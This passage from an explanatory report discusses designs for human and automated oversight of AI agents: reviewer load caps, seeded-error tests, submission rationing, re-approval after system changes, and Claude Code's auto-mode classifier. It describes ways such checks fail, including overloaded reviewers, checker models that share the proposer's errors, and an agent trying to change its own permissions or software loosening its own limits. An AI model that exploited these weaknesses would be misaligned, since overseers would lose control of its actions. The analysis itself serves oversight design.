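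Sorting actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up. When 400 payments of $450 go to the wrong account, each one looks low-risk, and so does sending a permitted file to a permitted auditor. A sorting rule therefore needs running totals and some record of where data came from.

Some companies relax approval as an agent builds up a good record. A longer record is stronger evidence, but even after 300 risky actions without a serious error, an agent's true error rate could still be as high as 1%. A record of routine actions is little evidence of how the agent would handle a risky one.

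### Load caps and seeded errors

Reid and colleagues also propose a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. For a reviewer with time for 80 cases a day, a company might set the cap at 60, or 75% of her capacity. Above the cap, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers, rather than let each review get shorter.

To set the cap, a company needs to know at what load reviewers' judgement starts to suffer. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how often they override the system. A company can check whether the reviewers were right, which these figures don't show, by seeding known errors among real cases. It can first measure how many errors reviewers catch in difficult cases when they have plenty of time, then how many they catch in similar cases at normal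 load. The difference shows how much the load impairs their review.

The experiment with 1,053 testers worked in the same way, with one seeded error per person. Judging an individual reviewer takes many more seeded errors. If she catches 16 out of 20, her true catch rate could be between about 58% and 92%. If she catches 160 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 74% to 85%, but collecting that many results without overloading her queue could take months, so most companies would have to measure teams instead.

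Seeded errors also cover only the mistakes somebody thought to plant. A company that had never imagined an altered supplier file would not test for one. Replaying its own near misses would help, since its designers did not foresee those mistakes. The company must also make sure a seeded payment cannot go out even if the reviewer approves it.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent or reverse its actions, not only to approve them. Knight's technology staff could have benefited from such authority. All these measures seem sensible, and some are cheap, but Reid and colleagues have not tested them.

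### Limits on submissions

If reviewers may work only a fixed number of hours, the company must decide what happens to the remaining cases. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) considered this problem for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit work and AI has made submissions easy to produce. When the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years.

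Naito proposes three steps:

1. Score each submission by features that a computer can count, without judging its quality. With equal weights, a patent application with three times the median number of claims, twice the median length and half the median number of references would score 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Anything below the median counts as 1, so a short reference list cannot offset a long text.
2. Cap the reviewers' total hours, for example at 100 a week, and carry unfinished work over to the next week.
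3. Charge a price in time for submissions that exceed the normal score or number, so that software cannot produce thousands of them at almost no cost.

For example, a person with a verified identity might have to wait in an office for two hours or more for each extra submission. Naito does not recommend this version because it would be especially hard on disabled people and those who live far away.

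The main benefit of a cap is that it makes rationing visible. Without one, an overloaded office still rations its attention, but by hurrying reviews, which nobody records. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Queues and refusals are also unwelcome, but applicants can see them and complain.

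The evidence for the full design is a simulation with assumed numbers. In the simulation, the design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone, from the fifth year to the eighth. This advantage disappeared in most runs if applicants learned to get around the score within about six years. Even in the median run, half of the demand exceeded capacity in the tenth year.

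A company faces an easier problem than a patent office because it controls its own agents. It could allow each team 40 review requests a day and let the team choose which changes matter most. Naito's analysis suggests that if the company limits only the number of requests, teams will likely put more into each one, so it would need to limit their size as well.

### New approval when the job changes

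The designs so far concern single decisions, but a company also approves the system that makes them, often only once. Erpenbach (2026) argues in *Board Oversight of AI* that this approval can stay on file while the system's role changes. For instance, a company may start ranking documents with a tool it approved for summarising them. People may also defer to an advisory tool until its advice is in effect the decision.

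Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review" to check whether the system still does the job the company approved. A major model update, a new supplier or a connection to another tool could reopen the approval. The board would also ask who now relies on the system and which decisions it influences.

Auto mode is an example of such a change. When a company approved Claude Code in early 2026, the agent asked before running most commands. Anthropic changed this default on several plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, though automated runs and a configuration for health data did not. A classifier had then taken over most of the approvals, even if the customer had changed nothing.

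Erpenbach offers an argument and some examples but no trial, and she does not say how large a change must be to require a new review. If every change did, a company with 20 AI tools that each change every fortnight would face about 520 reviews a year, and those would soon become a formality too. An easier first step would be to rerun a fixed set of old cases after each update and reopen approval only if the answers shift. That would not detect a change in how people use the tool, but a falling override rate might. When radiologists come to reject far fewer of an AI tool's findings, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues observed, a hospital has reason to ask whether the tool is still only advising them.

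### Systems that enforce their own limits

In CACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, the engineer Rahul Chandel proposes replacing routine human review with rules written into the software. He describes a messaging platform that sent two million notifications a second in 47 markets. Each new algorithm needed weeks of legal and compliance review, and in Europe such reviews once halted the whole operation for several weeks. Under his proposal, the software would enforce the rules instantly, keep a log and pause for human review in difficult cases. He claims that such systems have been more reliable than manual review, but gives no data.

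A reader objected that governance requires a separation of powers, and that Chandel was in effect letting companies write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would still set the rules and that he meant routine compliance work, not decisions about medical coverage or criminal justice. His reply answers much of the objection, and Citigroup's hard blocks show that limits set in advance can stop an error that a person has just approved. But in his article Chandel also wants systems to adjust their own governance as risks and markets change. Software that can loosen its own limits both manages and controls the decision, which is what Fama and Jensen warned against. Auto mode's default rules sensibly require the classifier to block an agent that tries to change its own permissions.

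A harder objection is that an automated reviewer may share the proposer's errors, as Li and Hai found for many pairs of models. When Anthropic first described auto mode, the classifier ran on an Anthropic model, and hiding the agent's explanations from it cannot help it catch errors that both models miss. As Naito points out, a fallible AI checker needs checking too, but people do not have to check every verdict. They can test the checker with seeded errors and outside attacks, as Apollo did, and repeat the tests after every update. Such tests work best for known kinds of error, so the case for self-governing systems is strongest where the rules are clear and mistakes are reversible.

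People may also lose the skill to take over from the machine. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, but don't say how many. If a company with 1,000 cases a day picked 20 at random for reviewers to decide, the work would take about two hours a day at six minutes a case. If the reviewers decided before seeing the machine's answers, the company would have 5,000 comparisons after 250 working days. A machine that was wrong 1% of the time would have made about 50 errors in those cases, enough to show what kinds of mistake it makes.

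The hybrid confirmation tree keeps people in practice without such a reserve, because the first person judges every case. Auto mode lets its users fall out of practice, since they may go for weeks without judging a command. The first commands they then see are those that the classifier has repeatedly blocked.
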